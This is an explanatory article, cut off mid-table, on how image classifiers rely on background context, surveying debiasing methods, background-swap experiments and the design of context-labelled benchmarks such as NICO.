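# Recognising objects in unseen contexts: testing and debiasing image classifiers

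## Objects, contexts and their combinations

An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. It may label a photograph of a dog on snow "cat" because most of the cats in its training photographs stood on snow and none of the dogs did. The dog and the snow are both ordinary, but their combination is missing from the training photographs. Surroundings are a common cause of such errors, and machine learning researchers have built many datasets and training methods to test for and reduce them. Understanding their claims requires a few terms and, more importantly, a clear idea of which combinations of object and surroundings each test contains.

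### The terms, on an invented example

The *object class* is the label the classifier must predict. The *context* is anything else that varies in the image and does not define the class. In the snow example, it is the ground under the animal. A *combination* is one class paired with one context. A dataset can therefore be arranged as a grid, with a row for each class, a column for each context and the number of training images in each cell. The counts below are fictional.

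| | Grass | Water | Snow | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The grid holds 220 images, 110 of each animal. Grass, water and snow occur in training, and four of their six cells contain images, so the *coverage* is four in six. Including the desert column would lower it to four in eight, so a coverage figure means little without the list of contexts it counts. Real datasets have more contexts, and their image counts usually fall more steeply from common contexts to rare ones. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019), which introduced the NICO photograph collection, describes a natural pattern in which a few visual contexts are common and most are rare. Contexts are *long-tailed* when their counts within a class follow this pattern.

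The *training distribution* is the population of images from which the training set is a sample. The *test distribution* is the population on which someone judges the classifier. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, describe both with one product, which for a single class and a single context reads

p(class, context, image) = p(class, context) × p(image | class, context).

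Only the proportions in the grid, p(class, context), change between training and test. What dogs on snow look like, for instance, stays the same. This idealisation makes the problem easier to reason about, but real test photographs may come from a different camera or show different breeds of dog.

Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that grows as the prediction gets worse, ERM picks the classifier f with the smallest average loss

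(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM gives every image the same weight, so each combination contributes to the sum in proportion to the number of images in its cell. The ten dogs in water contribute 10 of the 220 terms, or under 5%. The formula does not include context. ERM is also the baseline for any *debiasing method*, a change to training, data or features intended to stop the classifier from relying on context.

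A crude classifier could ignore the animal and answer "dog" on grass, "cat" on snow, and at random in water. It would get 200 training images right, plus an average of 10 of the 20 in water, for an accuracy of 95%. It would score 95% again on new images in the same proportions, so the average would not reveal that it ignores the animal. The classifier relies on a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between context and class that holds in the training data but may not hold in use.

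*Worst-group accuracy* is meant to reveal this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form one group for every pair of label and context and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The crude classifier's worst-group accuracy is 50%, its score in water. But the figure covers only the groups in the test set. If the test also included dogs on snow, the same classifier's worst-group accuracy would drop to 0%.

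### Rare combinations, unseen combinations and new contexts

A dog in water is a *rare combination* because only a few training images show it. A dog on snow is an *unseen combination* because no training image shows it, although some show dogs in other places and some show cats on snow. A dog in the desert is in a *new context* because no training image of any class shows a desert.

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines two sets of combinations. The first contains the combinations that occur in training, four in the grid. The second is larger and contains all six combinations of the classes and contexts seen in training. Dog on snow and cat on grass are only in the second set, and anything in the desert is in neither. Mahajan and colleagues use the term "compositional shift" when the test distribution includes combinations that are only in the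 second set. They contrast this problem with the more commonly studied one, in which every combination has training images but some have far more than others.

A little probability shows how the evidence differs between the three. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a class into a factor for the features that define the object, a factor for the context and a factor for how common the class is. Write this out for dog and divide by the same expression for cat. If, within a class, an animal's looks have nothing to do with where it stands, the odds are

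dog : cat = [p(animal | dog) / p(animal | cat)] × [p(context | dog) / p(context | cat)] × [p(dog) / p(cat)].

The classes are equally common, so the last ratio is 1, and the ratio for the context comes straight from the grid:

- In water it is (10/110) ÷ (10/110) = 1, and the animal alone decides.
- On snow it is 0 ÷ (100/110) = 0. A zero wipes out whatever the animal contributes, however dog-like the dog.
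- In the desert it is 0 ÷ 0, which is not a number. The training data leave the answer open.

A neural network does not store such a table, and its estimates will not match these frequencies exactly, so in practice the zero corresponds to a strong bias towards "cat" rather than certainty. Mahajan and colleagues similarly find that, when a model predicts class and context jointly, the distribution that ERM learns gives zero probability to any combination absent from training.

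Dogs in water are therefore hard to recognise because they are scarce. Ten images may be too few for a classifier to learn what a wet, half-submerged dog looks like, but the water itself is not evidence against "dog". In some other rare combinations, the context does point to the wrong class. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographed birds on land and water backgrounds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the usual background for landbirds. Moving the ten dogs in the grid from water to snow would have the same effect, since snow would then count ten to one against "dog". A training image whose context is unusual for its class is usually called a *bias-conflicting example*, whether or not the context is misleading.

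### Why success in one condition does not carry over

Very different rules can fit the same 220 images. The table gives four, with the accuracy each would reach on tests with equal numbers of dogs and cats. The table is fictional, like the grid.

| Rule | Common combinations | Rare (both animals in water) | Unseen (dog on snow, cat on grass) | New context (desert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context only, with a coin toss in water and desert | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
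| Context on grass and snow, the animal elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The animal, with any sand-coloured area taken for a dog's coat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The animal everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every rule but the coin-tossing one gets all the training images right, so training accuracy gives no reason to prefer the rule that works everywhere.

The rule that uses context on grass and snow has a worst-group accuracy of 100% over all four combinations in the training data, but it still misclassifies every dog on snow. A classifier can therefore score well on rare combinations and fail completely on unseen ones. Reweighting can raise the score on rare combinations by multiplying the loss on images from small groups, so that ten dogs in water count as much as a hundred, but it has no effect on a combination with no training images.

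A classifier that has learned to disregard grass, water and snow in unseen combinations with animals may still fail on desert. Wiles and colleagues require several values of an attribute to occur in training, because only then can a model learn invariance to that attribute. Three backgrounds meet this requirement, but they do not guarantee that the invariance extends to a fourth, especially one whose colour resembles part of an animal, as the desert's does the sand-coloured coat.

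A familiar context can be harder than a new one, so the conditions have no fixed order of difficulty. The rule that uses context on grass and snow, for example, handles the new desert context perfectly but fails on snow. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) explains why in terms of picture styles. Suppose CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, trains on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, and is then tested on a sketch of a dog. It may have learned that sketches belong only to the classes it saw as sketches. A style wholly absent from training carries no such false association. Partial exposure to a context can therefore cause harm that no exposure would avoid, so a tester needs a separate score for each condition.

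### One name for several conditions

The literature does not distinguish these conditions by name. Yang and colleagues use "attribute generalization" wherever p(context | class, object features) is zero in training, which covers both a dog on snow and a dog in the desert. Their benchmark includes two kinds of dataset under this label. One is a version of NICO++, a larger successor to NICO, with every class and context pair that had fewer than 75 images removed from the training set. The other tests on backgrounds that, by their description, do not appear in the training images. Wiles and colleagues define "unseen data shift" by p(context) = 0, regardless of class, so it covers only the desert. Their "low-data drift" means a context that is scarce overall, like water in the grid, so a dog on snow would not count merely because dogs are scarce there.

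Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, also use "long-tail" for backgrounds that appear rarely or never in the training data. "Out-of-context" is ambiguous too. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, point out that some researchers use it for contexts nobody has observed before and others for contexts that are unusual for the class. NICO has its own terms for biases.

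The most common term for generalising to unseen combinations is compositional generalisation, which Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) define in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* as predicting unknown combinations of known concepts. Kempf and colleagues use "domain generalization" only for a domain that is absent from training. Combinatorial generalisation, a near-synonym, has no agreed definition according to *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026). In one form the paper describes, a model is trained on blue circles and red squares and tested on blue squares.

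Two counts are enough to classify a combination of class and context, whatever it is called. The first is the number of training images that show the class in that context, and the second is the number that show that context with any class. The counts are 10 and 20 for a dog in water, 0 and 100 for a dog on snow, and 0 and 0 for a dog in the desert.

### What counts as context

Context usually means background, but it can include much more. He and colleagues include the scene ("cat on snow", "airplane in sunrise") and attributes of the object itself, such as colour, action and shape ("white bear", "climbing monkey"). *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) adds camera angle and accompanying objects. Pose also counts, since a dog lying down is still a dog. For Kempf and colleagues, style is what varies, and Wiles and colleagues give the example of the hospital that took a mammogram.

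Madras and Zemel define one object as a context cue for another if the two often occur together and the cue is easier to detect, using its larger area in the image as a proxy for ease of detection. Roads are a cue for cars, and grass is a cue for cows. By this definition, a photograph of the inside of an aeroplane is out of context for the class "airplane" because it shows no sky. They also try a looser definition based on the gist of the whole scene, which identifies different images as unusual. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, treat the mismatch between an object and its background as a distance instead of dividing backgrounds into matching and mismatching.

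These choices affect which cells of a grid are empty. Zhang and colleagues' "water" context includes swimming, pools and rivers. If a dataset's only dogs in water are in pools, the cell for dogs in water is filled, but a dog in a river may be as unfamiliar to the classifier as an unseen combination. Attributes pose a different problem, because colour is context for the class "bear" but part of the definition of the class "polar bear". *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the birds photographed against the sky all have their wings spread, so a method that removes the influence of the sky may also remove the influence of the wings.

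Wang and colleagues also note that some cells will stay empty whatever the budget, because some combinations, such as fish in the sky, are hard to photograph. Empty cells matter for methods that divide the training data into *environments*, subsets that often hold one context each, and train the classifier to behave alike across them. In the grid, only water could serve as an environment by itself. Grass has no cats and snow has no dogs, so neither gives the classifier two classes to distinguish.

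Context can also be useful. Janouskova and colleagues show a photograph of a dog that can be identified only because its owners are in the background, and they object to calling every frequent pairing of object and background spurious. Background can also add nothing or mislead, as in their example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, which is easy to mistake for a snow leopard. Madras and Zemel likewise grant that people often find context useful, for speed as well as accuracy. Whether a correlation should be called "spurious" therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. If the photographs it classifies will always combine objects and backgrounds in the same proportions as the training grid, snow is good evidence for "cat". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants only the highest overall accuracy may be worse off with a method that suppresses such correlations.

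## How correlated contexts cause classification errors

A classifier that treats context as evidence can read the animal correctly and still give the wrong label. Suppose a training set holds 200 dogs and 200 cats, with 5 of the dogs and 100 of the cats on snow. A new photograph shows a dog on snow whose appearance favours dog over cat by 4 to 1, meaning that this look is four times as common among the training dogs as among the training cats. The class totals are equal, so the odds formula from the previous section reduces to two ratios:

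dog : cat = 4 × [(5/200) ÷ (100/200)] = 4 × 1/20 = 1/5.

The context favours cat by 20 to 1, which outweighs the animal's appearance, so the classifier labels it a cat at odds of 5 to 1. The same animal can get a different label if the training set has different numbers of each animal on snow.

| Dogs on snow | Cats on snow | Appearance, dog : cat | Context, dog : cat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
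| 100 | 100 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | Dog at 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 20 | Cat at 5 to 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 4 : 1 | 0 : 1 | Cat, whatever the appearance |

The last row is an unseen combination, and its zero again overrides any evidence from appearance. Statisticians commonly handle such zeros by adding one imaginary image to every cell. The context would then favour cat by 101 to 1, and the classifier would label an animal "dog" only if it looked overwhelmingly like one.

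In the training population, "cat" is a good guess for the second row. If 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the look in question, there are 4 such dogs and 20 such cats on snow, so five in six of these animals are cats. But where equal numbers of dogs and cats are on snow, four in five animals with that look are dogs, so guessing "cat" is usually wrong.

The formula assumes that an object's appearance is unrelated to its surroundings within a class, which is often untrue in real photographs. The dogs on snow may mostly be huskies, for example, or have snow on their fur. The correct appearance ratio would then compare dogs on snow with cats on snow, and it could be well above or below 4.

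A neural network turns pixels into features, some of which may mix animal and ground, and adds up the weighted features to get a score for each class, rather than computing two separate ratios. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a network with one feature for the animal and one for snow could reproduce the calculation as ln 4 − ln 20 = −1.61, which is again odds of 5 to 1 for cat. Training may not produce these weights, so the network may rely on snow more or less than the counts justify, and only a test can show how much.

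### Why training favours the context

Training rewards a classifier for using context whenever context predicts the label. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) observes that any correlation between images and labels that holds on the test set can improve measured performance. If 80% of the animals in the invented snow photographs look like their own class and 20% look like the other, a classifier that uses only appearance gets 80 of the 100 cats and 4 of the 5 dogs right, for an accuracy of 80%. A classifier that answers "cat" for everything on snow gets 95%. On a test with equal numbers of cats and dogs on snow, the first classifier would still score 80%, but the second would drop to 50%.

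An ordinary held-out test therefore does not reveal the fault and even ranks the worse classifier first. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Stranger Things* about standard benchmarks, where the same objects tend to appear together in both the training and test images.

Context features also tend to be easy to learn. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With the usual loss, the adjustment from one image is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. At the start, when the classifier gives every animal a 50% chance of being a cat, each photograph on snow has a gap of 0.5. Snow looks much the same in all of them and often fills most of the frame, so the adjustments to its weight add up. The gaps for the 100 cats total 50 and move the weight towards "cat", while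 those for the five dogs total only 2.5 and move it the other way. Cats vary in pose, size and colour, so the adjustments from their photographs agree less on any single animal feature.

Once snow alone gives a 95% probability of "cat", the gap for each cat on snow is only 0.05, a tenth of what it was. Those 100 photographs now contribute little to learning what a cat looks like. The gaps for the five dogs are still large, but a big network can fit five images by memorising details found only in them.

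This sketch describes a simple model with ready-made features, and deep networks are more complicated. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were also better at classifying from backgrounds alone. They leave open whether networks need background signal to reach their reported accuracy, or whether the training procedure or the type of network biases them towards using it.

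### Camera traps, swapped backgrounds and missing companions

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or motion, so each one records many animals against nearly the same background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 such images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes. They trained classifiers on images from ten of the locations, then tested them on images taken at the same ten locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

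The background is only part of the explanation. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to a box around the animal, both error rates fell, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. A crop keeps some background, along with the location's lighting and camera angle. Adding more photographs from the same training locations helped only slightly. On cropped images, accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training data per location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of it.

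A new camera location is a new context as the previous section defines it, so these figures do not measure performance on unseen combinations. They still matter to anyone who trains a classifier on images from a few sites and then installs cameras elsewhere. For this reason, four annual contests on recognising animals in camera-trap images, including the one that *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) describes, split their training and test data by location.

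Beery and colleagues also tested *detectors*, which draw a box around each object they find. The detectors' mean average precision, a score that is high when a model finds most objects with few false alarms, fell from about 77% to about 71% in unfamiliar places, where finding an animal was apparently easier than naming it.

Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the background by editing photographs. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, to form ImageNet-9, then pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. In one test set, each object's new background came from another image of its own class. In a second, it came from an image of a random class. Both sets have the same editing flaws, such as rough edges and traces of the original scene, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on background. The difference was 13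 to 22 percentage points for networks trained only on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the second group relied less on background. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

Networks trained on images with the objects removed reached roughly 40–50% accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 11%. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the classifier answer with the background's class. That figure reflects the worst case, so the gaps of 6 to 22 points are a better guide to the effect of an arbitrary change of scene. ImageNet-9 also labels a background only by the class of the photograph it came from. A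 "fish" background may be a riverbank where dogs are common, so the random pairs are a mixture of common, rare and unseen combinations.

Nearby objects can mislead classifiers in the same way as scenery. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues studied classifiers that list every kind of object in an image. The training data, from the COCO-Stuff collection, had 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. For the 20 object classes that depended most on a usual companion, the classifier's mean average precision was 66.2% on images with the companion and 24.5% on images without it.

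Some of this gap may come from the score itself, because average precision tends to be lower when fewer test images contain the object, and images without the companion are scarce. Singh and colleagues also note that the two kinds of image look different; skateboards without riders, for instance, appear from a wider range of viewpoints. But a skewed score cannot explain the results of their interventions. Multiplying the loss on companion-free images by ten raised the lower score to 30.4% but reduced the higher one to 60.8%. Their own method splits the network's final features into two halves. When an object appears without its companion, only one half learns from the image, which pushes that half to represent the object itself. This method raised the lower score less, to 28.8%, but left the higher one almost unchanged at 66.0%.

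### Recent tests of detectors and classifiers

These demonstrations used networks that are now old, and two studies from 2026 look for the same fault in newer models. Both arrange images along a scale of how strongly two things go together, instead of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar. The measure is *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] ÷ [−ln p(a, b)].

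Here p(a, b) is the share of images that contain both a and b. The score is 0 when a and b occur together as often as they would by chance. It is 1 when they always occur together and approaches −1 as p(a, b) approaches 0. In the invented set of 400 images, 105 of them on snow, cat and snow score 0.46, while dog and snow score −0.54.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) applies the measure to objects and scenes. The researchers ran an object detector over about 1.8 million photographs from 365 kinds of place and counted which objects occurred where. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with a pub and −0.18 with a zen garden. They then cut objects out of photographs, pasted them into scenes across the whole range of scores, and tested five detectors but no classifiers. Depending on the detector, missed objects rose by 90% to 227% and total predictions fell by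 31% to 44%. False alarms also fell. Usually the detectors failed to propose a usable box around the object, rather than mistaking it for something else.

A detector can fail by making no prediction, but a classifier has to choose a label. The detector's choice is often between "dog" and no prediction, so the odds between dog and cat do not describe it. The detection results are good evidence that modern vision models depend on context, but they do not measure how often a classifier would confuse two classes.

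Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that detectors did best at moderate compatibility and worse at both extremes. The same pattern appeared in unedited photographs. Compared with the middle fifth, average precision was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and position for objects in typical scenes, and that a pasted object may fall outside it. This explanation is less convincing for unedited photographs, which contain no pasted objects. Objects in highly typical scenes, such as kitchens full of utensils, may instead be harder to detect because they are smaller or more crowded.

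Bersch and colleagues instead report that recognition declines steadily as an object and its background grow further apart in meaning. The two findings may be compatible, because distance in meaning is different from how often an object and background appear together. For example, kitchens and bathrooms are similar in meaning, but few photographs of bathrooms contain a toaster.

Gairola and colleagues applied NPMI to pairs of objects and tested both detectors and classifiers. For each class, they compared photographs where it appears with typical objects (the top fifth of its NPMI scores) and with atypical objects (the bottom fifth). Every model family did better when the accompanying objects were typical.

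| Model | Task | Gap in points, typical minus atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, larger version | Detection | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detection from text prompts | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a simple classifier on top | Classification | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Detection | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Classification | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Classification | 11.0 |

These gaps are calculated from different scores for different model families, so the table does not show that classifiers are worse than detectors. CLIP and OpenCLIP use the same score, and OpenCLIP has the larger gap even though it was trained on about 2 billion captioned images and CLIP on 400 million. More data of the same kind evidently does not remove the dependence on context. The comparison also leaves out the middle of the scale, so it could not have shown a peak there like the one Zlotnikov and colleagues found.

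Some objects, such as a toaster and a giraffe, are almost never photographed together, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 synthetic scenes that show an object with up to five others. In one group of scenes, the objects never occur together in the training images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, to classify COCO's objects. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell only from 91.3% for objects alone to 88.6% when four typical objects were added, but from 92.0% to 48.0% when the added objects were atypical.

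Generated images might be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to context, so the researchers asked people to name the objects in an earlier version of the scenes. People identified the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and 97.3% of scenes with never-seen companions, while the model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the model, not the images, is at fault.

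Gairola and colleagues also reduced the gap by pasting unlikely companion objects into the training images. Fine-tuning on these images raised the classifier's score on never-seen pairs from 62.6% to 96.1%, but an existing method that pastes in objects regardless of how typical they are reached 95.0%. On real photographs, the gap between typical and atypical companions shrank from 5.5 points to 3.9, and the existing method again achieved most of the improvement. Some of the new method's training material came from the same image generator as the test scenes, so the results on real photographs are more reliable.

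### What context is good for

When an object is blurred or half hidden, its appearance may favour the right class by only 1.2 to 1, and the surroundings may hold most of the usable evidence. A classifier that has learned to ignore the surroundings is then close to guessing. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2023) measured this effect by pasting objects from ten classes onto backgrounds. Each class had one usual background, either a plain colour or a type of scene. One test paired objects and backgrounds at random. The other kept the usual backgrounds but degraded the objects with blur, fog, noise and similar effects.

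The researchers trained 170 models on each of the two datasets, using ERM, several debiasing methods and a range of settings. Models that did better on random backgrounds tended to do worse on degraded objects, with correlations of −0.938 for coloured backgrounds and −0.877 for scenes. On the coloured-background dataset, ERM scored 29.1% in the random-background test, where the background was misleading, and 95.2% in the degraded-object test, where it was helpful. Fish, the strongest existing debiasing method they tried, scored 41.1% and 92.7%.

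The second test makes context look more useful than it often is, because every degraded object in the test has its usual background. In ordinary use, a blurred dog may appear against an unusual background, such as snow. How much the lost accuracy matters depends on how often objects are hard to see and how often their surroundings are typical. A tester can estimate both from the photographs the classifier will receive.

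A network can also depend less on context without becoming worse at recognising degraded objects. Ying and colleagues argue that it should represent object and background separately, giving the object most of the weight and the background just enough to break ties. They added training images of objects on random backgrounds and of backgrounds without objects, and trained the network to identify the background in the latter. With scene backgrounds, this raised accuracy slightly above ERM's in both tests, from 35.4% to 36.8% on random pairings and from 71.9% to 73.9% on degraded objects.

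### Diagnosing a classifier

The easiest check, which needs no model, is to count the training images for every combination of class and context, then compare the classes' shares within each context, as in the odds calculation. If the ratio is as lopsided as the 1 to 20 for snow, a dog may have to look very distinctive to be classified correctly in that context. Combinations with no images should be listed separately. If nobody has labelled the contexts, a scene classifier can supply provisional labels, which is how Zlotnikov and colleagues labelled COCO photographs, but someone should check a sample by hand.

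Next, measure accuracy separately for each combination, on photographs that played no part in training, and report the number of images beside each figure. If a classifier gets 8 of 10 dogs on snow right, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The wrong answers are informative too. If dogs on snow mostly come out as "cat" while dogs on grass are rarely mistaken for anything, context is the likely cause. For classifiers that list several objects, Singh and colleagues offer a ratio that needs only object labels:

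bias(ski, person) = average predicted probability of "ski" in ski images with a person ÷ the same average in ski images without one.

A value well above 1 suggests that the classifier depends on the person. The value is computed on a fifth of the training images, held back for this purpose.

Background swaps can distinguish a misleading context from one where the animals are harder to see, which accuracy per combination cannot do. A tester can cut the dogs out of their photographs, paste them onto backgrounds from other dog photographs and then onto snow from the cat photographs, and compare the classifier's scores on the two sets. The first set controls for editing damage, as in ImageNet-9. Ying and colleagues also swap the object while keeping the background. The classifier's output should change more when the object changes than when the background does.

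Plain backgrounds are a useful addition to the control but a poor substitute for it. Bersch and colleagues place objects on black, white and random noise to see how recognisable they are by themselves. But these images are unlike normal photographs, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors missed 13% more objects on solid colours and 32% more on smooth noise. In images with the object removed, the hole can also reveal the object's size. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on images without objects, twice the accuracy of guessing.

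Cropping an image to the object is quicker than cutting the object out. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew boxes around objects in ObjectNet, a test set of household items in cluttered rooms. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% on full images to 70.3% on the cropped images. But cropping also enlarges the object and removes other things the classifier might reasonably have named, so the improvement does not prove that the background misled the classifier.

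If the classifier does badly on real photographs of dogs on snow, and its accuracy on the pasted dogs drops only on snow, it is using snow as evidence against "dog". If it classifies the pasted dogs equally well on both backgrounds, the real dogs on snow are probably difficult for another reason, such as distance, glare or an unfamiliar breed, and a method that suppresses context is unlikely to help.

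## Building a test from photographs labelled by context

To test how a classifier handles dogs on snow, a tester needs real photographs of dogs on snow and must know how many such photographs were in the training set. Most image collections cannot provide that number because their labels name only the object. A context test uses photographs labelled with both object class and context, and the tester uses the context label to decide which photographs to train on and which to keep for the test. When He and colleagues built NICO this way in 2019, they had to make most of the decisions that any such test requires.

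### Choosing classes and contexts

He et al. chose ten animals and nine vehicles from 272 candidate classes in COCO, preferring classes that look very different from each other. This makes errors easier to interpret. If a classifier confuses a dog with a wolf, the cause may be their resemblance, but if it confuses a dog with a bird, the surroundings are a more likely cause.

To choose the contexts, they looked up which tags often accompany each class in YFCC100M, a large collection of tagged photographs. They discarded tags that went with only a few classes and sorted the rest by hand. Shared contexts matter because, if only dogs appeared on snow, removing the photographs of dogs on snow from the training set would remove all the snow, and the test would measure performance in a context the classifier had never seen.

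NICO covers only part of the full grid of classes and contexts. Its 188 "contexts" are combinations, because each class has its own list of nine or ten and a context is counted again for each class that has it. The ten animals have 100 combinations but only 33 different context labels, so NICO fills 30% of the 330 cells in their full grid. Snow and grass each occur with nine of the animals, while 16 of the 33 labels, such as "in circus" for elephants and "in hole" for rats, occur with just one. Contexts like snow are a good place to start when holding out combinations, because many other classes still show the context in training.

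### Collecting and screening the photographs

He and colleagues searched Google and Bing for each class paired with each of its contexts, as in "dog on snow". From the top results, they kept the images that showed both the right class and the right context, and tried to keep the numbers similar across the contexts of a class. They collected nearly 25,000 photographs, or about 130 per combination. The counts still vary widely, from 87 dogs in the street to 280 on the beach, and from 50 cats in water to 274 at home. These counts depend on what the search engines returned and what the team kept, not on how often each combination occurs in the world, so the tester still has to choose the proportions for the training set.

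Screening removes most of what a search returns. For NICO++, Zhang and colleagues used more than 32,000 search phrases, downloaded over a million images and kept the 232,400 that two annotators both accepted. Some difficult images still got through. *SimpleDG* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which describes an entry in a contest that used NICO++ photographs, mentions images in which the object is extremely small and others that show objects from several classes. Small objects are a particular problem because classifiers are usually trained on a random crop of each image. If the crop misses a cat in the snow, the classifier learns from a patch of snow labelled "cat".

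### Fixing the training counts

Once every photograph has a context label, the tester can decide how many images of each class to take from each context. The four settings that He and colleagues describe are each defined for one class at a time.

| Setting | How the images of a class, such as dog, are divided | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | At random, ignoring context | Familiar combinations in familiar proportions |
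| Proportional bias | Every context is in both training and test, in different proportions | Common and rare combinations |
| Compositional bias | Some test contexts have no dogs in training | Unseen combinations or new contexts |
| Adversarial bias | As above, but other animals do appear in those contexts in training | Unseen combinations with a misleading context |

The definition of compositional bias does not specify whether the training set shows other animals in the contexts missing for the target class, so two tests with this name can measure different things. Under adversarial bias, other animals appear in those contexts. He and colleagues call a context "confounding" if it appears only with other classes in training but with the target class in the test. Snow is confounding for dogs if the training set shows cats but no dogs on snow, and the test set shows dogs on snow. The full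 version of this setting also tests the other classes in contexts where the training set showed the target class, such as testing cats on grass after training on dogs on grass.

Under proportional bias, the *dominant ratio* describes how unequal the counts are:

dominant ratio = images in the dominant context ÷ average number of images in each other context.

At a ratio of 5:1, the dominant context in a class with ten contexts gets only 5 of every 14 images, or 36%. He and colleagues also combined the two kinds of bias by training on seven contexts per vehicle class and testing on the other three. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 37.07% when the seven training contexts were equally common to 33.73% when the dominant ratio was 5:1. The unbalanced training set therefore lowered accuracy even in contexts it did not include.

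A fair comparison between training sets with different numbers of contexts keeps the total number of images constant, as He and colleagues did within each setting of their data analysis. Otherwise, the set with more contexts will often have more images too, and either could explain an improvement. The choice of test images can also confound the comparison. When the researchers raised the number of training contexts from three to seven, accuracy on vehicles rose from 40.61% to 44.03%, but the test covered all the contexts. The network trained on seven had therefore seen more of the test's combinations of object and context, which could explain the gain even if it was no better at unseen combinations.

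### Measuring the shift

NICO's name comes from "non-i.i.d.", where i.i.d. means independent and identically distributed, the usual assumption that training and test images come from the same population. To measure how far a split departs from this assumption, He and colleagues define the *Non-I.I.D. Index* of a class C:

NI(C) = ‖ (mean of g over training images of C − mean of g over test images of C) ÷ σ ‖₂.

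Here g is a *feature extractor*, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and σ is the standard deviation of each number over all the images of the class. The double bars mean squaring the numbers inside them, adding the squares and taking the square root.

Suppose g produces two numbers for each dog. The first responds to snow and averages 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the test, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The second responds to ears and has the same average in training and test. The index is then √(2² + 0²) = 2. For the same photographs, an extractor that did not respond to snow would give 0, and one with two identical snow features would give √8, or about 2.8. He and colleagues accept that the value depends on the extractor, and they use the index to follow trends with one type of network.

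Another possible reason for caution is that He and colleagues measured an index of 3.85 even with a random split of the animals, where the proportions of contexts in training and test differ only by chance. Changing the proportions raised it only to between 4.17 and 4.53. For vehicles, the index was 3.20 with a random split and 4.44 to 4.90 in the combined setting. He and colleagues attribute the high starting values to NICO's cluttered scenes and unusual viewpoints, but a random split puts such images in both the training and test sets. With the 50 features in their network and about 800 training and 200 test images per class, chance alone would produce an index of only about 0.6.

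Overfitting is a more likely explanation. The network learned its features from the training images, so it probably responds more strongly to those images than to new ones of the same kind. This would also help explain why the index correlates with test error (r = 0.95) on classes from ImageNet, since a class that the network has overfitted will have both a high index and many errors. To measure the photographs rather than the network, a tester should use the same fixed extractor, trained on other images, for every split, and also report the value for a random split.

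### Holding out combinations

Wang and colleagues used NICO's ten animals to build a test with rare and unseen combinations of animal and context. For each animal, they put seven contexts in the training set, with image counts that follow a long-tailed distribution, and held out the other three. Three rows of their table, with the labels shortened, show the arrangement.

| Class | Training contexts, commonest first | Held-out contexts |
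|---|---|---|
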